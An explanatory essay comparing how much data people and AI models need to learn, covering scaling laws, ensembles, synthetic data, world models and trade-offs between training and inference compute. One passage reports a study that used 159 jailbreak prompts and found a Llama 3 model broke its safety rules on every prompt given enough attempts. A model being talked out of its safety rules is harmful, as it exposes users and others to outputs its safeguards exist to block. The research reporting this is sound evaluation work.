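The same post describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) that kept players from using some of this knowledge in a simple platform game. They drew objects as plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on and added distracting shapes. In other versions, they made similar things look different or turned the game on its side. When the main visual cues for objects were all masked at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Many said they had resorted to memorising moves.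 Most of the changes had little effect on a learning program tested on a smaller version of the game, because it had never relied on the cues.

A slowdown of more than ten times shows that much of people's speed on a new game comes from prior knowledge. The slowdown is still small next to AlphaStar's 13,300 years, although the games differ and Dubey's players kept other knowledge, such as a basic sense of space and cause. The objection that people start with prior knowledge is also weak against the child-language studies, since a newborn has no vocabulary and very little experience.

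### Learning the next skill

It is fairer to compare an experienced adult with a trained network than with an untrained one. A trained language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use new software correctly after reading its documentation once. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares this to a child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped animal that looks like a horse. The child learns the word at once because years of experience have already taught them about animals, and general training may prepare a model in the same way.

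Patel has a good reply. If general training had really made models efficient learners, developers would not need so much data to add each further skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. AI companies, by contrast, hire experts to convert old documents into polished Word files, to draft realistic securities filings and to write up market research, and Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of them. They produce worked examples and explain their reasoning, and they write marking schemes. In reinforcement learning the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, by his account, where a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. (The number varies a good deal, and was only 16 for the smaller of Ficek and colleagues' models.)

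Both descriptions can be true because they refer to different standards. One example may be enough for a model to use a notation correctly today. A company selling a product wants the skill to work almost every time, for millions of customers, without anyone supplying the example again. Its spending shows that more examples make the product better. To settle how much more data models need than people, we would have to know how many examples a model needs to do as well as a new employee in the first week, and the spending doesn't show that.

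Patel's argument still counts against the claim that the gap has closed. If a model could learn a lasting, reliable skill from a handful of examples, companies would have little reason to pay for thousands.

### Learning to drive

These objections all apply to driving, because the learner is nearly grown, has good eyesight and needs very little practice. Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours, which is 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles.

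If every real mile counts as training, Waymo has used more than 300,000 times as much practice as the teenager, and Tesla about 17 million times. But a teenager after 20 hours is a beginner, and both companies want a system that drives better than people. The teenager has also spent 16 years, or about 93,000 waking hours, learning how objects move and what people are likely to do. At the same average speed, Waymo's real miles come to 6.7 million hours and Tesla's to 333 million, or about 70 and 3,600 times the teenager's waking life. Patel, who also counts those 16 years, estimates a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000.

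The post's author thinks the teenager's practice is only the last stage of nearly two decades of education. Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a few dozen hours of practice with Waymo's data, but says the brain still does better when the data is equal. He argues that no known general learning method would produce a driver as good as a person, even if it spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then had 30 hours in a car. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

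The author replies that the size of the car's computer may explain much of this. Larger models generally need less data to reach the same performance, but the driving model has to fit on the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is more than 4,000 times as large. The author acknowledges that nobody knows whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Still, a company that can't enlarge its model has to rely on more data to improve it.

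The author gives a 60% chance that a known type of game-playing program, scaled up to more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Byrnes anticipated this kind of answer and rejected it.

The car's limited memory is a good reason not to treat Tesla's 10 billion miles as the least data any AI system would need. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes, because researchers could train an enormous program in a data centre, where memory is much less of a constraint, and let it drive a simulated car. Neither side cites anyone who has achieved human-level driving that way from a human amount of experience, and the author concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. Even the hopeful guess allows two years of driving, hundreds of times a teenager's 20 hours. Patel's example of robots also suggests that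 AI systems need far more data than people. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one.

### What remains of the gap

The size of the gap depends mostly on what one counts as data and which skill one has in mind.

| What is counted | Person | AI system | System's data as a multiple of the person's |
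|---|---|---|---|
| Language up to adulthood | 200 million words | 10–100 trillion tokens | 50,000–500,000 |
| Language needed to form yes/no questions reliably | At most about 60 million words | More than 7 billion words for GPT-2 | Over 100 |
| Language and senses, in Patel's estimate | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | Roughly 100–10,000 |
| Vision up to age 12 against text, in bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | About 1/15 |
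| Driving, including the teenager's earlier life | 93,000 hours | 6.7–333 million hours | About 70–3,600 |
| A new notation, shown in the model's input | Often one example | Often one example | About 1 |

The person has more data only in the row on vision, and blind children's success with language is a strong reason not to rely on that row. The factor of half a million in the top row is also a poor guide, because it includes the data models use to learn things people don't know. Factors of a hundred to a few thousand look more plausible for a skill that both people and models acquire, though the figures for question formation and driving are rough.

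The view that capable AI must match human efficiency also depends less on lifetime data totals than on how many examples a trained system needs for its next task. A trained model sometimes needs only one, but nobody has measured how often one example is enough for work of professional quality.

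## Using more compute to learn from less data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3%, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers therefore have more and more reason to use methods that learn more from the same text, even if those methods need much more compute. People seem to need between a hundred and a few thousand times less data than models to learn the skills they share. How much of that gap can extra compute close?

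### What a larger model saves

The simplest way to use compute instead of data is to make the model bigger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. It is the average, over the tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.

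N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to its limited training data. A, B, a and b are constants from the fit. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

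Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained to test its conclusions. Chinchilla used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on about four times as much data. It scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

The law also gives the amount of data that a larger model could save. Suppose a developer starts with the best possible split of a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters reduce the size term by about a% of its value, and the lost tokens increase the data term by about b% of its value. At the best split these changes cancel:

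a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. In an infinitely large model, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow until it equals the old total, so the model reaches the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published constants this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Other fits give similar answers:

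| Fit | a | b | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 times |

The second row comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published graph. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the fit worse. For the third row, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) assumed that the two exponents were equal.

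Patel uses this result in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to answer people who attribute human efficiency to brain size. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain is perhaps 20 times as large as a leading model. But he points out that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten, and he concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

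His figure applies to a model that starts from the best split, roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers rarely train the models they sell at that ratio, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes, because a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run. With Besiroglu's constants, an infinitely large model would need only about 100 billion tokens to match the loss of a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, a 100-fold reduction in data. A model with 38 billion parameters would achieve most of that reduction, matching the same loss after about 720 billion tokens. Today's models therefore use so much data partly because developers choose to save money on inference. Even so, a 100-fold reduction falls well short of the 50,000-fold gap in language up to adulthood.

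Neither 7 nor 8.5 should be treated as a precise limit. The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and data, which may be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law that couples the two terms, and on one collection of training runs that law's error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla law's. The Chinchilla law also fits badly when data is very scarce relative to model size. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. An infinitely large model would be far outside the range anyone has tested.

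Equal loss doesn't mean equal ability either. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that in 2022 language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, so people's advantage must lie in something the loss doesn't measure directly.

The constants describe one way of training, in which the model sees most of its text only once. A different method could have different constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues encourage researchers to look for methods with larger exponents.

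### Repetition and ensembles

An obvious option is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports that in experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly. With too many passes, a model starts to overfit, meaning it memorises accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

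Kim and colleagues looked for ways to keep improving a model with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. They first tuned the usual approach of adding parameters and passes over the data. This soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The infinitely large model in the formula would probably perform poorly if developers trained it this way.

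The first improvement was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Training keeps restoring the parameters that encode patterns found in many places, so the effect is mainly to fade the quirks of single documents. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model performed as well as the usual approach would have with 2.09 times as much data.

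Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different document order, and combined them into an ensemble by averaging their scores for each possible next token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the limit the team estimated for a single model of any size.

An ensemble can predict better than a single model trained on the same text, partly because a model trained on little data makes errors that depend on chance. If each member's score for a token is a sensible estimate plus an independent random error, averaging K members divides the variance of the error by K. Kim and colleagues found that the loss approached its limit at a rate close to 1/K, which fits this explanation. They also cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that different members may learn different clues. For example, a passage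 may contain several clues that it is about fishing. Once a model has learned to use one of them, it already predicts its training text well, so further training does little to teach it the others. A second model may happen to learn a different clue, and averaging the two models' predictions makes use of both.

This also explains why the models that work best in a large ensemble are not the ones that work best alone. The team got better results by doubling the number of passes and halving the weight decay. These changes made each member overfit more, but averaging removed much of the harm. Averaging can't remove a mistake that every member makes or supply a fact that the text doesn't contain.

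The best ensemble they trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each, and was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much data. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an estimate for an ensemble with infinitely many members, each infinitely large. That estimate corresponds to a loss of 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the usual approach, so the typical probability given to the right token rises from 2.4% to 4.2%.

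An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, but developers can avoid most of the extra compute through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of its size. Even distilling a single model into a new one of the same size produced a better model than the original. The extra compute is therefore needed mainly in training, and running the new model can take no more compute than running any other single model of its size.

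### Hundreds of passes

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger saving with a 1.8-billion-parameter model and only 100 million tokens. Training every member of an ensemble from scratch takes a lot of compute, so q0 collects many members from each training run. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, starts high and falls over two passes through the text. q0 then saves a copy of the model, raises the learning rate again to push it towards a different solution, and repeats the cycle.

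After a few cycles, each new copy also learns to match the previous copy's probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone. If the next word is "sofa", the previous copy may also have given "couch" a high probability, so the new copy learns that the words are related. Finally, q0 sets each copy's weight in the average using a small sample of text kept out of training. Some of the copies given more weight are fairly poor on their own but correct the others' errors.

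After 960 passes in total, the ensemble matched reference models trained on 12.9 times as much text. Mandal and colleagues used a different reference from Kim and colleagues, so this does not mean that q0 saves more than twice as much data as Kim's method. An ordinary ensemble of eight separately trained models already matched reference models trained on about 10 times as much text. The new techniques raised that to 12 times with the same number of passes, and nearly four times as many passes raised it to 12.9. Most of these results come from a single training run, and the team did not distil the ensemble into one model.

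The data saving required a lot of compute. The models processed 96 billion tokens over 960 passes, about 75 times the 1.29 billion that the reference models would have needed.

Training on repeated text can also easily waste compute. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier recipe for 100 million tokens reached its best loss of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and then got worse with more. They adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to the size of the run and used ensembles, which lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and to just under 3.20 with ten times as much. More compute kept helping, but the tenfold increase raised the typical probability of the right token only from about 3.8% to 4.1%.

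Other methods change the text instead of the training schedule. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid or replaced some tokens, or had the model predict text from right to left. The model's task then differed slightly on each pass, which reduced overfitting.

### Generating new text from old

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a method that goes further, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which generates new documents. Developers use software to find pairs of documents on similar subjects in the training text, then train a model to write one document of each pair from the other. They then run that model on the whole collection and add its output to the training data. To write the second document, the model has to infer which ideas it shares with the first. Ordinary training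 doesn't require this because it treats documents as unrelated.

The developers tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The models answered questions better than models trained on repeated text, and achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. Returns from additional text diminish, so if each doubling improved the answers by the same amount, 60% of the improvement would correspond to about six times as much text (20^0.6). Because these models were much larger than Kim's or Mandal's, the results are some evidence that extra compute can reduce the amount of data needed outside very small experiments.

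Some useful training data can be made without human text. The same post describes an experiment in which a model first trained on 160 million tokens of patterns on a grid, each produced by a different simple rule. To predict the next state of the grid, the model had to infer the rule from what it had seen. Ordinary training afterwards was 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than without this preparation, and the grid patterns helped more than ten times as many tokens of web text did. The model had gained a useful habit rather than knowledge about the world. This kind of preparation may not help with every skill, as Yang and colleagues found with nested brackets.

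### Practising inside a learned model

A system that takes actions can learn from less real experience by using that experience to train a model of its environment. Given a situation and an action, the model predicts the next situation and any reward. The system can then practise inside the model as much as its compute budget allows.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes two such programs. One of them, EfficientZero V2, plays Atari games. Before each move, it samples possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses more compute on the promising ones. It also goes back over old games with its latest model, so it can learn something new from the same game later in training.

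In a standard test, a program gets about two hours of real play on each of 26 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference score is 1, EfficientZero V2 had an average of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. Its results varied widely between games. It beat the human score on 15 of them, including Asterix, where it scored 62,000 against 8,500. On Private Eye, which rewards long and systematic exploration and so favours a player with prior knowledge, it scored 100 against the human's 70,000 or so.

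Dreamer 4 learned to play the building game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It trained a model that generates video of what the game would show after each action, then practised only inside that model. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of decisions in the right order, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it from recordings alone. Earlier programs that learned from recordings used 100 times as much data and did substantially worse. The video model learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the player's keyboard and mouse data.

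Both programs work in small worlds with fixed rules. Nobody has demonstrated a learned model of the wider world that is good enough for a language model to practise in across many subjects. Self-driving cars are a useful intermediate case. Waymo and Tesla both train their systems in learned simulators, and the systems still need vastly more driving data than a person does. When real practice is easy, as it is when a program can run code and observe the result, there is little reason to simulate the result instead.

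### Does imagined experience count?

In a comment on the same post, Byrnes objects to treating these programs as efficient learners. His example is AlphaZero, a board-game program that played 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

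He adds that imagined experience takes up some of people's waking hours instead of adding to them, because someone who is replaying a memory or playing chess in their head notices little else. If repeated and imagined experience counts, q0 learned from 96 billion tokens, not 100 million, and it looks much less efficient than the models it matched.

A person's count is also uncertain. The post suggests that the brain uses something like a learned model and replays past experience. Another commenter asks whether people run such simulations mostly unconsciously, perhaps many times faster than real events. If they do, a person's 20 hours of driving practice could include much hidden rehearsal. Byrnes does not find this plausible. Nobody in the discussion estimates how much rehearsal the brain does, so this part of the dispute is hard to settle.

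Which count to use depends on the purpose. Byrnes wants to know how brains and current AI methods differ, so it matters that a program needed millions of imagined games. Doctors studying a new disease can pay for more compute, but real cases are scarce. Byrnes accepts that repeated and imagined experience helps when compute is plentiful and data is limited. His objection is a good reason to doubt that programs like EfficientZero V2 learn the way people do, but it isn't evidence against the view that compute can replace some real experience.

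### Comparing the savings with the gap

| Method | Scale of the test | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large model | Formula only | 7–8.5 times | The best split of compute |
| Kim's best trained ensemble | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times | Tuned repetition |
| Kim's estimated limit | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times | Tuned repetition |
| q0 | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times | Reference models |
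| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours of Minecraft | 100 times, with better results | Earlier programs that learned from recordings |

These figures can't simply be multiplied together, because the methods overlap. Kim's limit already assumes infinitely large models, for example, and q0 is itself a kind of ensemble. Even if the largest saving for language held for a model that now needs 10 trillion tokens, the model would still need about 775 billion, nearly 4,000 times the number of words a person takes in by adulthood.

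The q0 experiment can also be compared more directly with human learning, because 100 million tokens is within the range of what a person hears and reads while growing up. After 960 passes over that text, the ensemble got 49% of the questions right on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing gives about 25%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the text came from the web and the models had no senses or teachers. But it suggests that repeating a human-sized amount of text, even with a great deal of compute, doesn't come close to producing a model that matches an educated adult.

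A data saving measured by loss may also not carry over to a particular skill. Ten times as much text did not help Yang and colleagues' models answer yes/no questions, so a method equivalent to ten times as much text might not help either.

It is risky to assume that the language results would hold at full scale. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the savings will persist beyond that, but they acknowledge that their estimates are noisy. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is more than 6,000 times as large as their largest test. The compute could also become prohibitive. Their single model with strong weight decay had seven parameters for every token and made eight passes. In the same proportions, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have 70 trillion parameters and need

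6 × (7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is about 11,000 times the compute needed to train a model with 50 billion parameters for one pass over the same text. In Kim's experiment, this recipe cut the data needed by only about half. A larger run might not need the same proportions, but nobody has shown which proportions would work.

The methods Kim and colleagues tested seem to shift the data curve without making it steeper, which bears on Patel's claim that people are on a different curve. In the Chinchilla law, a method that only reduces B saves the same multiple of data at every scale, while a method that increases the exponent b saves more as the amount of data grows. Kim and colleagues fitted separate curves for the usual approach, for strong weight decay and for ensembles, and the exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24. At 0.24, halving the part of the loss that more data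 could remove takes about 18 times as much data, whichever method the developer uses. By contrast, Frank's comparison of children with small models found that children learn words faster as they go, so saving a fixed multiple of data would leave a growing gap between models and children.

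## How repeated attempts and checking improve answers

A developer who can't get more training data can still use compute on a user's problem, by having the finished model write many candidate answers and checking each one with a verifier. How well this works depends heavily on the verifier. Real verifiers make mistakes, which can cancel much of the benefit, but from here on we assume a perfect one that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one.

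### Why checking can be easier than finding

A person might factor 8,633 by dividing it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the 24th prime, 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking grows quickly with longer numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Finding those primes from their product by trial division would take more than 10²⁹⁰ divisions, and no publicly known method could do it on today's computers.

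Anyone can check a finished Sudoku, however long it took to solve, by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. Software can check some useful work too, by running a program's tests or verifying every line of a formal proof. Other answers are hard to check. A delivery company can easily confirm that a route is shorter than 500 kilometres, but it is hard to confirm that the route is the shortest possible.

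### The chance of success in k attempts

Let p be the success probability, the chance that one attempt at a given problem is correct. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt, the attempts are independent, so the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

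With a perfect verifier, this is also the chance that the system hands over a correct answer.

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% with 1,000 attempts and 95% with 3,000. For any small p, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. Training that raises p from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore has about the same effect as making ten times as many attempts.

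If p is 0, no number of attempts helps. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability would eventually solve any problem. But a program that chose 100 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write one particular answer with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

Failed attempts alone can't show whether p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is tiny or zero. Brown and colleagues ran eight small Pythia models on competitive programming problems, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts at each. That makes a p above about 0.0003 unlikely for any one problem. But p could still be one in a million, in which case three million attempts would probably produce a success, or it could be far smaller.

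### Why coverage rises slowly

Other models gained a lot from repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a model from the company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On competition mathematics, one of the smallest Pythia models, with 160 million parameters, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of that 57% may be lucky guesses, because Brown and colleagues checked only whether the final answer matched. They read 105 correct solutions to school-level problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but those solutions came from a much stronger model.

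Average coverage rises much more slowly than it would if all problems were equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from the same data, in which one model's attempts at mathematics problems succeed 27% of the time on average. If p were 0.27 for every problem, the formula would give 96% coverage after ten attempts. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

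Five invented problems show what happens. The table gives the chance of solving each one within k attempts.

| Success probability p | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Average coverage | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% |

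Once a problem comes within reach, its chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with further attempts. But each tenfold increase in attempts brings only one more problem within reach, so the average success rate rises by about 20 points each time.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out the general rule. Suppose first that the problems' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share still unsolved after k attempts is

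∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. If p were 0.5 for every problem, ten attempts would leave only about 0.1%. More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the share still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls like k^(−b). This power-law decline can be very slow. When b is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

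The researchers checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts designed to make models break their safety rules. As the formula predicts, success on each item approached certainty exponentially with more attempts, while average success across items mostly followed a power law. The exception was a Llama 3 model that broke its rules on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed. Because none of the prompts were nearly impossible for that model, its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

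Early attempts should therefore help far more than later ones. Average scores are also a poor guide to how much compute a particular hard problem will take, because that depends on the problem's own p.

### Checking each step

One wrong step often ruins a long piece of work. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. A whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 37,600 tries. If the verifier can check only finished work, the system takes about 3.8 million steps on average before it succeeds.

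If a verifier can judge every step, the system can repeat each step until the verifier accepts it. When each try has a 90% chance of success, a step takes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, tries on average, so a 100-step task takes about 111 tries.

Checks still help when they are less frequent. If the verifier checks after every m steps, each block of m steps succeeds with probability 0.9^m and takes an average of 1/0.9^m tries. Completing all 100/m blocks therefore takes an average of 100/0.9^m steps.

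| Steps between checks | Average number of step attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 111 |
| 10 | 287 |
| 25 | About 1,400 |
| 50 | About 19,400 |
| 100 | About 3.8 million |

Frequent checks also make a weaker system much more competitive. A model that gets half its steps right needs 200 attempts at steps if the verifier checks each one, fewer than twice as many as the better model. Without those checks, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts at the whole task.

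This calculation assumes that the verifier can detect a wrong step immediately. In a Sudoku, a digit can break no rule and still make the puzzle impossible to finish. A perfect step verifier would have to determine whether a correct solution is still reachable, which may be as hard as solving the problem. The difficulty is greater in factoring, where nobody knows of a quick way to test whether each digit of a factor is correct. With such a test, a computer could find a 300-digit factor in at most 3,000 tests.

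In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a step verifier, a model that estimates whether a partial solution is likely to reach the right answer. To make its training examples, they had another model continue from each step several times and recorded how often it answered correctly. The verifier was useful but imperfect.

### Four ways to use inference compute

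Parallel attempts all start from the same prompt, and the formula for k attempts applies to them directly. They work well when the model has a reasonable chance of finding the right approach but often goes wrong. They can also run at the same time, which helps when there is a deadline. Their weakness is that one attempt can't use what the model worked out in another.

In longer reasoning, a model uses extra compute within one attempt to write out intermediate results, try alternatives and correct mistakes before answering. This raises the chance that each attempt succeeds (p) instead of the number of attempts (k), and it doesn't need an outside verifier. It helps most when the model already has the knowledge it needs but has to combine it over several steps, because more reasoning won't reliably produce a missing fact.

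In revision, the model sees an earlier attempt, and perhaps an error message or criticism, before trying again. Revision helps most when the attempt is nearly right and the feedback shows what is wrong with it. The olympiad system combined revision with parallel attempts.

Tree search generates several possible next steps, scores the partial solutions and continues only from the best. It can save a lot of computation on long problems, but only if there is a way to judge partial solutions.

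Snell and colleagues compared three of these methods on 500 competition mathematics problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by running the model 2,048 times on each one. Repeated revision worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was usually close. Harder problems needed a mixture of revision and fresh attempts. Tree search did better than parallel attempts on problems of medium to high difficulty, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

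Choosing the method by the problem's difficulty could match ordinary parallel attempts with about a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty. On easy problems, larger tree searches made the answers worse because they found wrong solutions that the imperfect verifier scored highly. The revision model also changed about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. With a perfect verifier, the system would have stopped before either happened.

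### Trading training compute for inference compute

Training compute and inference compute can both improve an answer, and Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one replaces the other. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero combines a trained network with tree search, so Jones could vary training and search separately. On a nine-by-nine board, a program with ten times as much training compute needed about one fifteenth as much inference compute to play at the same strength. This trade-off ended when the program was searching only a single position, because the search could not be reduced further.

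Jones had expected a unit of inference compute to improve play much more than a unit of training compute. He explains the result by saying that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. He also found that a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number won. He says this may be a coincidence, but it would fit the idea that both kinds of compute let a player consider more strategies.

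The rate at which extra compute per answer can replace training compute varies a lot between tasks. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated that for most language tasks, a developer could cut training compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer. For tasks where answers are easy to verify and many attempts can run in parallel, they expected that 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute could cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They had seen tradeoffs that large only in coding and formal mathematics.

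The best choice also depends on how much people will use the model, because training happens once. Suppose a small model takes X FLOP to train and Y FLOP to run over its lifetime, and a larger one has M times as many parameters but trains on the same data. The larger model takes M(X + Y) in total. For the same total, the developer could keep the small model and multiply its inference compute by

M + (M − 1) × X/Y

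Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, and inference about two, so the ratio of training compute to inference compute is three times the ratio of training tokens to generated tokens. Snell and colleagues used this to compare their model with one about 14 times as large, at equal total compute. If the models generated 0.16 times as many tokens as they trained on, the smaller one could use about 258 times its usual inference compute. If they generated 22 times as many, it could use only about 16 times. Extra inference compute usually gave better results on easy and medium problems, or when people used the model little. The larger model usually gave better results on hard problems or under heavy use.

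In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compares more recent language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. His summary gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, because models trained with less compute tend to use less for each token. His comparison also groups models of different ages and designs, so training compute may not explain the whole difference.

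He also compares two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token. The smaller one gained more per token on tau2-bench, an easier test. Extra inference may therefore help a weaker model least on the difficult work where it is furthest behind.

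Some evidence suggests that inference can substitute for training at a more favourable rate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. A hundred times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that the same gain from training would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI is reluctant to conclude much from this, because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

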